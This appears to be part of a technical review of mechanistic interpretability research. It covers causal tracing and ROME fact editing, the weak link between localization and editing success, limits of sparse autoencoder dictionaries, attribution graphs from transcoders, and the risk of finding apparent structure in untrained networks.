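In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where a model recalls facts. In the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they add noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely. They then restore one activation to its value from a run without noise and measure how much more likely "Seattle" becomes.

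Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

Meng and colleagues then restored activations at this token while holding its MLPs at their values from the noisy run. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, but restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. This is better evidence than the first experiment because it shows that the information has to pass through the middle MLPs. They concluded that these MLPs store facts. In their view, an MLP receives an activation that identifies the subject and outputs some of the subject's properties, which attention heads later copy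 to the end of the sentence.

### Editing a fact with ROME

To test this, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the down-projection matrix W of a single MLP. They treat W as a memory. A pattern of neuron values k, the key, identifies the subject, and the output Wk contains what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris:

1. Average the neuron values at the last token of "Space Needle" over several contexts to get k.
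2. Search for an MLP output m that makes the model answer "Paris".
3. Change W so that k produces m, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The new matrix is

W′ = W + a bᵀ

where b = C⁻¹k and a = (m − Wk)/(b · k). The matrix C records how neuron values vary together on ordinary text. For any neuron values x, the edit changes the output by (b · x)a, so it reads one number from x and writes a multiple of one fixed vector. This is what "rank-one" means. For x = k, the output becomes Wk + (b · k)a = m, as intended.

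In a test of 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the researchers rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the right answer was more likely than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name and generalized best around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts.

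### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

That comparison used averages over many facts. Middle layers can have both large tracing effects and successful edits on average, even if tracing doesn't help anyone choose the best layer for a particular fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the two for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and used ROME to edit each fact separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. They measured success by the rewrite score:

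rewrite score = (new probability of the false answer − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

A score of 1 means that the edited model assigns the false answer a probability of 1. To measure the tracing effect at each layer, the researchers restored the MLPs in a window of five layers and calculated how much of the right answer's probability this recovered.

The usual methods edit GPT-J in layers 4–9, and these edits worked even for the many facts whose tracing effect peaked in other layers. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, which measure edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

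These percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so the choice of layer mainly separates the last layer from the rest, and there was little other variation for tracing to explain. Scores on rephrased prompts are a better test because they varied more. For those scores, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation, and the tracing effect still added only 2.4 percentage points.

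One possible reason is that the model spreads most facts over so many layers that any edit changes part of the fact. To test this, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, tracing added only 0.2 points. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with another dataset, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them.

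### Attempts to rescue the link

Tracing restores a true answer, whereas ROME inserts a false one, so tracing might still help with a different kind of edit. Hase and colleagues tried four variants of the editing problem, testing each with ROME, a related method that spreads the edit over five layers, and ordinary training restricted to one layer or five. The table shows the most variation that tracing explained beyond what the choice of layer already explained.

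| Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|
| Insert a false answer (the original problem) | 0.2 points |
| Make the model give the answer it gave in the noisy run | 1.5 points |
| Make the true answer less likely | 0.3 points |
| Make the true answer more likely | 1.1 points |
| Make the model give the true answer despite noise on the subject | 3.2 points |

The last variant is the most similar to causal tracing, because it uses the same noisy input and aims for the same answer. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer. Nobody would need such an edit in practice. The result for erasing facts matters more, because researchers who want to remove dangerous knowledge from a model might expect tracing to show where it is.

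Hase and colleagues don't conclude that tracing is useless. It drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average. They also warn that their results cover only simple facts in models with at most 6 billion parameters.

### Where a fact is stored, where it is read and where it is easiest to change

Suppose a model stores the Space Needle's location in the weights of its layer 8 MLP, which adds "Seattle" to the activation for "Space Needle". An attention head in layer 20 copies "Seattle" to the end of the sentence. A researcher could edit the MLP in layer 14 to add a stronger signal for "Paris" whenever it receives the Space Needle's activation. The model would then answer "Paris", even though layer 14 played no part in recalling the original fact.

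Causal tracing doesn't answer any of these questions directly. Restoring the residual stream anywhere between layers 8 and 20 would bring back "Seattle", because the stream carries the answer through all those layers. Restoring an MLP's output is more specific, but that output also depends on what earlier layers computed from the clean input. Zhang and Nanda found that using noise as the corruption can also make the peak look sharper.

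Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, although only some do. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. If so, a successful edit in one of these layers is poor evidence that the layer held the original fact.

### How an edit can open a new route

Makelov and colleagues explain why edits work in so many places by comparing ROME with patching along a direction. Patching from neuron values x′ into x along v changes the MLP's output by

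(v · x′ − v · x) Wv

The patch reads a number from the activation and writes a multiple of one fixed vector, as a rank-one edit does. For any such patch, some rank-one edit changes the MLP's output in exactly the same way at the patched token. The edit is permanent and also affects every other token, but in the researchers' tests this made a negligible difference to the model's predictions.

The reverse is only approximately true, because a direction of length 1 often can't produce a large enough change. Makelov and colleagues therefore allowed v to have any length and replaced x with x − (v · x)v. This changes the output by −(v · x)Wv. To imitate a ROME edit, they needed Wv to point along a, and −(v · x) to vary with the input as b · x does. The solution has the form

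v = αW⁺a + u

Here α is a number, W⁺a is a pattern of neuron values that produces a, and u lies in the null space of W. W sends u to zero, so u can't affect what the intervention writes. But u does affect v · x, so the researchers can choose it to detect the subject. The intervention combines a disconnected direction, which identifies the subject, with a second direction that can write the new answer even if that second direction is normally dormant.

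In GPT-2 XL, this imitation closely matched ROME in layers 20 to 35, later than the layers with the largest tracing effects. When the researchers removed u, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. The intervention still wrote along the same vector, so the failure must come from how it reads. Nearly all the information about the subject had come from directions the unedited model does not use.

The three-unit network from the discussion of patching is a small example of this. Its first unit holds the input but has an output weight of 0, so it has no effect on the output. We can still change the output by editing that weight. If we set it to 4, an input of 1 produces 5 instead of 1.

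Makelov and colleagues also trained directions in GPT-2 XL's MLPs to replace one fact with another, so that the model would, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Patching along these directions often changed the answer. The effect disappeared when they kept only the part of each direction in the row space, and patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. Wu and colleagues' objection about testing on the training facts can be raised against this experiment, but not against the algebra linking patches and edits.

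An edit that opens a new route can still succeed, since its purpose is to change the model, but its success doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact. Makelov and colleagues compared the two interventions only by the rewrite score and the overall disturbance to the MLP's output, so they did not check whether related facts changed in the same way.

### Does a successful edit show where a behaviour is located?

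Many researchers also use edits to check a location they have chosen, treating the expected change in behaviour as evidence that they chose correctly. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests this reasoning on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method used probes to choose the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, then added a "truthful" direction to each head's activations.

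Using that method, Wang and Veitch found that editing the 16 chosen heads improved the model's answers much more than editing 16 random heads, which often had no noticeable effect. But the method calculates each direction from the same activations as the probes, so it may just work badly wherever the probes do. They therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these trained edits, editing the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training all the heads, but so did editing many of the random sets.

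Sixteen heads might give an editor too much freedom, so the researchers also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them each matched the result of training all the heads, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If several unrelated heads each work, success at one of them can't show that it is *the* location of truthfulness.

The edits were less local than this suggests. Each edit changed only the outputs of the selected heads, but its strength depended on the outputs of all 32 heads in the same layer. A "single-head" edit could therefore use information about truthfulness from the other heads in its layer. That makes the result less surprising, but the original inference still doesn't hold, because the edit succeeded through an arbitrary head. The chosen heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may be specially connected to how the model scores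 given answers.

### The case for finding the mechanism first

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that localization does help with editing if researchers look for the MLPs that first add the fact to the subject's activation. Causal tracing measures only effects on the output, so it may instead favour components that extract the fact and turn it into an answer. They studied Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they chose the layers where a probe's accuracy at predicting the sport rose quickly. For more varied facts, they identified the components that write the answer directly, then the MLPs that contribute most to the answer through those components.

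They trained only the chosen components to give new answers, keeping the number of trainable weights equal between most of the methods. Edits based on causal tracing and similar methods often did no better than training the whole model, which agrees with Hase and colleagues. Edits to the lookup MLPs held up better under harder tests:

- When the researchers changed individual athletes' sports and asked about them in multiple-choice form, the lookup edits gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the other methods.
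- When they retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes, models edited at traced locations recovered as much as 63% of the original answers for the other half. With lookup edits, the figure was about 20%.
- Probes on the early layers still found the original sport almost perfectly after edits at traced locations, but much less often after lookup edits.

The probe result is partly circular for the sports facts, because probes also helped choose the lookup layers. The other two results don't have this problem, and Guo and colleagues also compared against randomly chosen MLPs. But in some tests, such as changing the sport of every basketball player, most methods did about equally well. The retraining comparison also comes from a single task, because on the other tasks retraining was too easy or too hard to distinguish the methods.

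These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Many edits can change the answer to a prompt, but fewer remove the original information so thoroughly that other prompts or further training can't bring it back. Knowing where the model stores a fact does seem to matter for this kind of removal.

### What happens in newer models?

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up work on more models supports Hase and colleagues' conclusion, and its own method chooses layers by gradients instead of tracing. Tracing may also identify different layers for the same fact. In examples from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), an editing tool, the peak for the Eiffel Tower's location moved between layers 12, 16 and 20 when the wording of the prompt changed. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar dependence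 on wording in Qwen and Llama models. Formulas and descriptions of a rule had their largest effects in earlier layers, while particular instances of the rule had theirs in middle layers.

Even a clear peak in tracing results can be a bad place to edit. In Llama 3.1 and 3.2, *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) found that MLP effects for the subject's last token were largest in early layers, but editing there significantly damaged the models' general abilities, so the researchers edited middle layers instead. *Moir* (2026) also traced facts to early layers in Llama-3.1-8B, with a peak at layer 4, but used tracing to choose which layers to edit. The two projects use different editing methods, so the same location may suit one and not the other.

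Tracing can still be a reasonable starting point. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing which layers to edit in Gemma 3. On one test of generalization, editing the last three layers scored 70.9, editing traced layers scored 75.0, and choosing layers separately for each input scored 76.3. On the test of whether the edit worked, all three methods scored between 94 and 96.

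How well tracing predicts the best layers to edit also depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing effects correlated very closely with editing success in LLaDA (0.98) but much less in Dream (0.33), where edits kept working in later layers after the tracing effects had declined. These correlations compare layers, not individual facts, so even the LLaDA result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues. In both models, two other methods of locating facts agreed closely with tracing, which in Dream made the location more credible but no better as a guide to editing.

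Restoring an activation shows only that the information was present during that run. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), which tries to make models that process both images and text forget particular people, therefore combines tracing with tests on the weights themselves. One of these, weight transplantation, tests storage more directly by moving weights between models to see whether the knowledge moves with them.

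## Which features belong to the dictionary rather than the model?

Neurons, attention heads and layers exist whether or not anyone studies them. Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder train the units they study, so an entry in its dictionary may reflect the autoencoder's training rather than the model. Dictionary entries are often easier to describe than neurons, but this doesn't show that the model uses them.

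### What a sparse autoencoder optimizes

A sparse autoencoder processes an activation h in two steps. The encoder calculates how active each dictionary entry is:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ReLU turns negative values into zero, which allows most entries to be inactive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the entries' directions d₁, d₂, …, each multiplied by its entry's value:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b_dec

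Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty, whose weight λ the researcher chooses. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the values smaller. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k most active entries for each activation.

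This loss does not depend on what the model's later layers do with h. If two dictionaries rebuild the activations equally well, training favours the sparser one, even if the less sparse one matches the model's own features.

### How one entry absorbs another

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along a direction s and "snake" along a perpendicular direction n, both of length 1. Its activation is s for "sun" and s + n for "snake", since "snake" also starts with S. We can describe these activations with two different dictionaries:

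| Word | Matching dictionary | Penalty | Absorbing dictionary | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | s at 1 | 1 | s at 1 | 1 |
| "snake" | s at 1 and n at 1 | 2 | (s + n)/√2 at 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild both activations perfectly. The absorbing one needs only one active entry for "snake", because its "snake" entry includes the "starts with S" direction. Its encoder keeps the "starts with S" entry inactive on "snake" by computing (s − n) · h for that entry, which is 1 for "sun" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "snake". If one in twenty S words is "snake", the average penalty per S word falls from 1.05 to 1.02. The reduction is small, but reconstruction is equally accurate, so training will favour the absorbing dictionary.

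A researcher looking at this dictionary will find an entry that is active on "sun", "sand" and "silver", and label it "starts with S". The label is right for 95% of S words. But ablating the entry on "snake" has no effect, and the researcher would be wrong to conclude from this that the model ignores the word's first letter.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this problem feature absorption and proved that it lowers the penalty whenever one feature occurs only together with another. The proof allows decoder directions longer than 1, which exaggerates the reduction. With directions of length 1, the penalty for "snake" is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), where δ is the degree of absorption. As δ rises from 0 to 1, the penalty still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41.

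They also tested absorption in a setting where they knew the true features. They built activations from four perpendicular features and trained an autoencoder with four entries. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the entry for the first stopped activating whenever the second was present. A weaker form of absorption appeared even when, 5% of the time, the second feature occurred without the first.

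### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues studied a dictionary of about 16,000 entries from layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One entry seemed to represent "starts with S", but it did not activate on the token "short". An entry that activates on variants of the word "short" did so instead.

Researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short" and ablated the active dictionary entries one at a time. The "short" entry had by far the largest effect. They then removed from its direction the part that a "starts with S" probe reads. Ablating the rest of the direction had no significant effect, so the entry labelled "short" was supplying the first letter.

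This is good evidence that absorption affects how researchers would interpret a real model. It assumes that the model has a single "starts with S" direction, which the probe approximates. The last ablation supports this assumption for "short", because the direction the probe learned from other words also mattered for that word.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. They probably underestimated it, because they counted a case only if the main entries were inactive and a single other entry had a much larger effect than the rest. Their measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has moved the information about the first letter to another token by then. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders,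 instead measures how much each entry contributes along the probe's direction. This works in later layers but does not check whether the contribution affects the output.

Some researchers are trying to change the dictionary's structure. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges features in a hierarchy, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) builds its dictionary from subspaces instead of single directions. Both use the first-letter task to test for absorption.

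### Is there a right size for a dictionary?

Researchers have to choose how many entries a dictionary has, and the choice affects what the entries mean. A single entry in a small dictionary often splits into several in a larger one. For example, Chanin and colleagues found one entry for tokens that start with "L" and another for tokens that start with "l". This splitting is fairly harmless, because a researcher can easily recognize both entries and combine them.

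The problem would be more serious if no dictionary size gave the right units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its units have no smaller parts. They tested completeness by moving entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the entry added information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the entry duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had.

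Researchers compared dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 entries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The larger one had 657 entries with no close counterpart in the smaller one, including one for "make sure". Adding such entries to the smaller dictionary mostly improved the reconstruction. So the smaller dictionary left out some concepts, rather than just describing the same ones more coarsely.

Larger dictionaries can also have entries for combinations of features that the model represents separately. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes independently. A dictionary with six entries can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries can have one for every combination, so it needs only one active entry per object. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations for the same reason it favours absorption, even though the model has only six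 features.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary. It described each direction with about four of its own 2,304 entries. The entry for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

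This shows that many entries have meaningful parts, but not that those parts are the model's basic units. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, and it has the same bias towards sparse descriptions as the first. The model may also use "Einstein" as a unit even if its direction resembles a mixture of other directions. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist.

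### Do two training runs find the same features?

The features in a dictionary depend on the seed, the random numbers that training starts from, even when the size, data and model stay the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 entries on an MLP in Pythia-160M. They paired the entries one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

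The dictionaries shared only 42% of their entries. In a dictionary of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of a typical dictionary's entries had no match in any of the other eight.

The unshared entries were harder to explain on average, but some had very good explanations. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The entry's similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. A good explanation is therefore weak evidence that another training run would produce the same entry.

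In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined this with 96 dictionaries of 16,384 entries for layer 7 of GPT-2. They called an entry stable if at least 95% of the other dictionaries had a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of entries were stable and 10% unstable. These figures seem to show more stability than Paulo and Belrose found, but the models, layers and dictionary sizes differ, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions.

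Removing stable entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers removed more unstable entries to make the comparison fair, because those entries are active less often. Unstable entries also tended to represent more superficial patterns. Automatic explanations mentioned a "substring" for 39% of unstable entries and 11% of stable ones.

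### Why the subspace can be more stable than the features

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the unstable entries in different dictionaries span nearly the same subspace, even though few individual entries reappear from one dictionary to another. Similarly, two people can describe the same flat map with different pairs of axes.

To check whether this could explain the instability, they created artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. Different training runs recovered the eighty almost perfectly, while entries for the other twenty reappeared only about 25% of the time. The features in the plane were real, but the autoencoder couldn't identify them individually.

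In GPT-2, the shared subspace is much larger than a plane. By the paper's measure of effective dimension, the unstable entries fill 59–65% of the space, or about 450 to 500 of its 768 dimensions. Finding that two dictionaries share a region this large is a much weaker result than finding that they share a feature. The researchers also note that the artificial example doesn't prove that every unstable entry arises this way.

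The result changes what we can infer from instability. If an entry disappears with a new seed, the dictionary may have described real structure along different axes. Hu and colleagues cite this result as an example of an explanation that is stable at one level and unstable at another, and they recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis.

Stability across seeds doesn't show that an entry belongs to the model, either, because the sparsity penalty that causes absorption is the same for every seed. A hundred dictionaries could all contain a "starts with S" entry that doesn't activate on "snake". Comparing seeds can reveal arbitrary choices but not a bias that all the training runs share.

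### What does the reconstruction leave out?

Dictionaries don't rebuild activations perfectly. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the share of the variance that different kinds of autoencoder explained in the same layer of GPT-2:

| Kind of autoencoder | Active entries | Variance explained | Stable entries | Unstable entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty, as above | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
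| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each entry) | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The most stable dictionary in the table has the largest reconstruction error, so choosing by stability alone would lose more of the activation. But greater stability doesn't always come with greater error, since JumpReLU matches the lowest TopK error and has more stable entries.

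A dictionary with an error of only 10% can still miss something important, because variance doesn't measure importance. For example, if a signal that controls whether a model refuses a request accounts for 2% of the variance, a dictionary could explain 90% and leave this signal out completely. The novel entries that Leask and colleagues found show that part of this error consists of missing concepts.

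If researchers run the model on the reconstruction, its predictions get worse. Replacing the layer's activations in GPT-2 Small with their average also reduces predictive performance, and using the 768-entry dictionary's reconstruction instead avoided 88% of that reduction. Researchers can also add the reconstruction error back, as Chanin and colleagues did, so that the output doesn't change. But some of the model's behaviour may then depend on the error, which the dictionary doesn't describe.

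### Do dictionary features make better probes?

If dictionary entries match the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. For example, a probe that reads a few relevant entries should need fewer training examples than one that reads the whole activation. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes on the 16 or 128 entries that differed most between the two classes, and compared these probes with five standard methods that use the activations directly.

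They imagined a researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With plenty of training examples, this researcher would choose a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new data would fall slightly. Dictionary probes also didn't help on average when examples were few or classes were unbalanced. For wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs, they compared one dictionary probe directly with an ordinary linear probe and again found no advantage.

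For example, a dictionary entry described as "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing that phrase with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the entry did not activate at all on the French phrase. The description was accurate for English but did not indicate this limit.

The dictionary's measured benefit also depended on the comparison. Dictionary probes that read only the last token beat the standard methods on 2.2% of tasks. When the dictionary probes could use every token but the standard probes still saw only the last one, the dictionary probes won on 19.6%. This fell to 8.7% when the comparison included a standard probe that could also use every token. A study that stopped at the second comparison would have greatly overstated the benefit.

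Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even the model's true features might improve probes only slightly, because ordinary linear probes already work well. They therefore don't treat this result as a general case against sparse autoencoders. It is evidence against the practical claim that current dictionaries make probes more reliable. It is weaker evidence against the claim that dictionary entries correspond to something in the model.

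### From a dictionary to a replacement model

A dictionary describes activations at one place in the model, but not how the model computes them. To study that computation, researchers use a transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input using a few active features. They can then replace the MLP with the transcoder and trace the computation from feature to feature.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a version at Anthropic in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of the MLP in layer ℓ is

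ŷ_ℓ = W₁→ℓ a₁ + W₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Wℓ→ℓ aℓ

Here a₁ holds the feature values in layer 1, and W₁→ℓ determines what those features add in layer ℓ. The loss again combines an error term with a sparsity penalty. The error term compares only the outputs of the MLPs, so the transcoder may reach the same output by different steps. For example, if the model computes something gradually over five layers, the transcoder could produce all five contributions from a single feature in the first.

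The researchers replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer language model in this way. The replacement model predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of the test prompts. This figure understates the replacement's overall accuracy, because the researchers excluded tokens that the original predicted with at least 80% confidence. Still, the replacement often predicts a different token, partly because errors in early layers affect the input to later ones.

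### What an attribution graph leaves out

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model. They add an error term wherever a reconstruction differs from the original, and they freeze the attention patterns and normalization at their original values. These corrections guarantee that the model gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

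With these values frozen, the effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. The researchers draw these effects as an attribution graph. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from those features to "DAG". A full graph is too large to read, so the researchers typically remove about 90% of its nodes, which reduces the share of the behaviour it explains by about 20%.

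An error term appears in the graph as a node with no inputs. It can affect later features, but the researcher can't trace it back. Suppose a feature receives 3 units of input from one feature, 2 from another and 1 from an error node. The graph then leaves one sixth of the feature's input unexplained.

Freezing attention leaves out a different part of the computation. The graph shows what information an attention head moves, but not why the head attends to a particular token. The word "National" has little influence in the "DAG" graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where other tokens attend. This omission would be serious in the task with Mary and John, because the S-Inhibition heads act on the Name Movers' attention. A graph with frozen attention could show the model copying "Mary" without showing why it copied that name rather than "John".

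### How well do interventions confirm the graphs?

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected model may use different mechanisms from the original. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and may diverge elsewhere. For example, 6x − 9 and x² both equal 9 at x = 3, so checking only that point would not show that they differ. At x = 4 the line gives 15 instead of 16, and at x = 0 it gives −9 instead of 0.

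They therefore changed the original model's activations along a feature's direction and checked whether other features and the output changed as the graph predicted. They report that the results were "generally qualitatively consistent" with the graphs, with some deviations. This test is much better evidence than the matching output, because the graphs could have failed it. It supports a graph's main influences more than their exact sizes, and it doesn't rule out other routes that the graph omits. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) likewise says that the graphs only partially reveal the model's steps.

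A replacement can also match the original on a whole dataset and fail on new inputs. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two numbers, but the second number is always larger in the researcher's data. The rule "output the second number" then gets a perfect score and is easier to understand than the model, but it gives the wrong answer for (5, 3). This is another case of non-identifiability, so researchers need to test a simplified model on inputs that differ from those used to build it before they rely on it.

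### Can a dictionary be useful without being unique?

Many researchers who accept these results still defend dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. On this view, dictionaries can divide the same activations in different ways, and each may help researchers notice something useful.

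There is some evidence that dictionaries can help researchers find flaws in datasets and models. Kantamneni and colleagues found an entry that responds to ungrammatical sentences, which led them to suspect errors in a standard grammar dataset. They used the majority verdict of three language models as better labels. On sentences where the original labels seemed wrong, the entry matched these better labels considerably more often than an ordinary probe did. The probe could also have drawn attention to the errors, so the dictionary was helpful but not essential. They also cite earlier work in which dictionary features helped researchers find and remove bias in a classifier.

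Researchers can also make dictionaries more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues collected entries from several training runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. The new dictionary depends less on one seed, although it would keep any absorption that the original dictionaries shared.

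The defence works well when researchers use a dictionary to form a hypothesis and then test it in the original model. If changing an entry has the predicted effect, it doesn't matter much that another dictionary would have divided the activations differently. The defence works less well for claims about everything a model represents. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a full list of features could help show that a model will never lie. A researcher who finds no deception feature in one dictionary can't conclude that the model will never lie, because a dictionary trained from another seed might contain one, or a more specific entry might have absorbed it.

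## Why do untrained networks yield structure that looks interpretable?

Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and asked it what the people were feeling. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009) reports that the signal differed significantly between the photographs and rest in 16 of 8,064 voxels, the small blocks into which a scanner divides the volume. Several of these voxels formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

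The threshold was p < 0.001, so about eight voxels of noise should pass it by chance. The researchers counted only groups of at least three voxels, but this is weak protection because neighbouring voxels have similar noise. When they corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25. The correction was already standard in the software, but in the later journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of 260 comparable studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not used it.

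### Sentiment in a random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on a BERT model with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged each layer's activations over the tokens, and found the directions along which these averages varied most. Along some of these directions, the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. A probe also predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance.

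The researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple tests, and they don't expect the weak correlations to stay significant after such a correction. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because in a larger experiment with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat random guessing. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies with random weights, although the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers.

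The probe on a random network probably detects something real. Each word has its own vector even in a random network, and the average of the vectors in a sentence keeps a trace of every word. The probe can therefore pick up words like "dreadful", which appear mostly in negative reviews. More data would make this result more certain, so no statistical correction will remove it. Researchers go wrong when they compare the probe only with random guessing and conclude that BERT has learned to compute sentiment.

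Correcting for multiple tests doesn't prevent biased selection. Bennett and colleagues warn against choosing the voxels with the highest correlations and then reporting those correlations. A researcher would make the same mistake by picking the neuron that best tracks sentiment and reporting its correlation on the sentences used to pick it.

### Dictionaries for random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the usual scores for sparse autoencoders depend on the language model having learned anything. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each in five versions:

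| Version | Token vectors | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomized except token vectors | Learned | Random, with the same mean and variance as the learned weights |
| Fully randomized | Random, matched in the same way | Random, matched in the same way |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | New random noise each time a token occurs | Learned |

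For each version, they trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream at several layers, using 100 million tokens of text. Each autoencoder's dictionary had 64 times as many entries as the stream has dimensions, with 32 active at a time. They drew 100 entries at random from each dictionary and used Llama 3.1 70B to write an explanation for each. They then gave Llama passages with some tokens marked and had it predict from the explanation whether these were the tokens that activated the entry.

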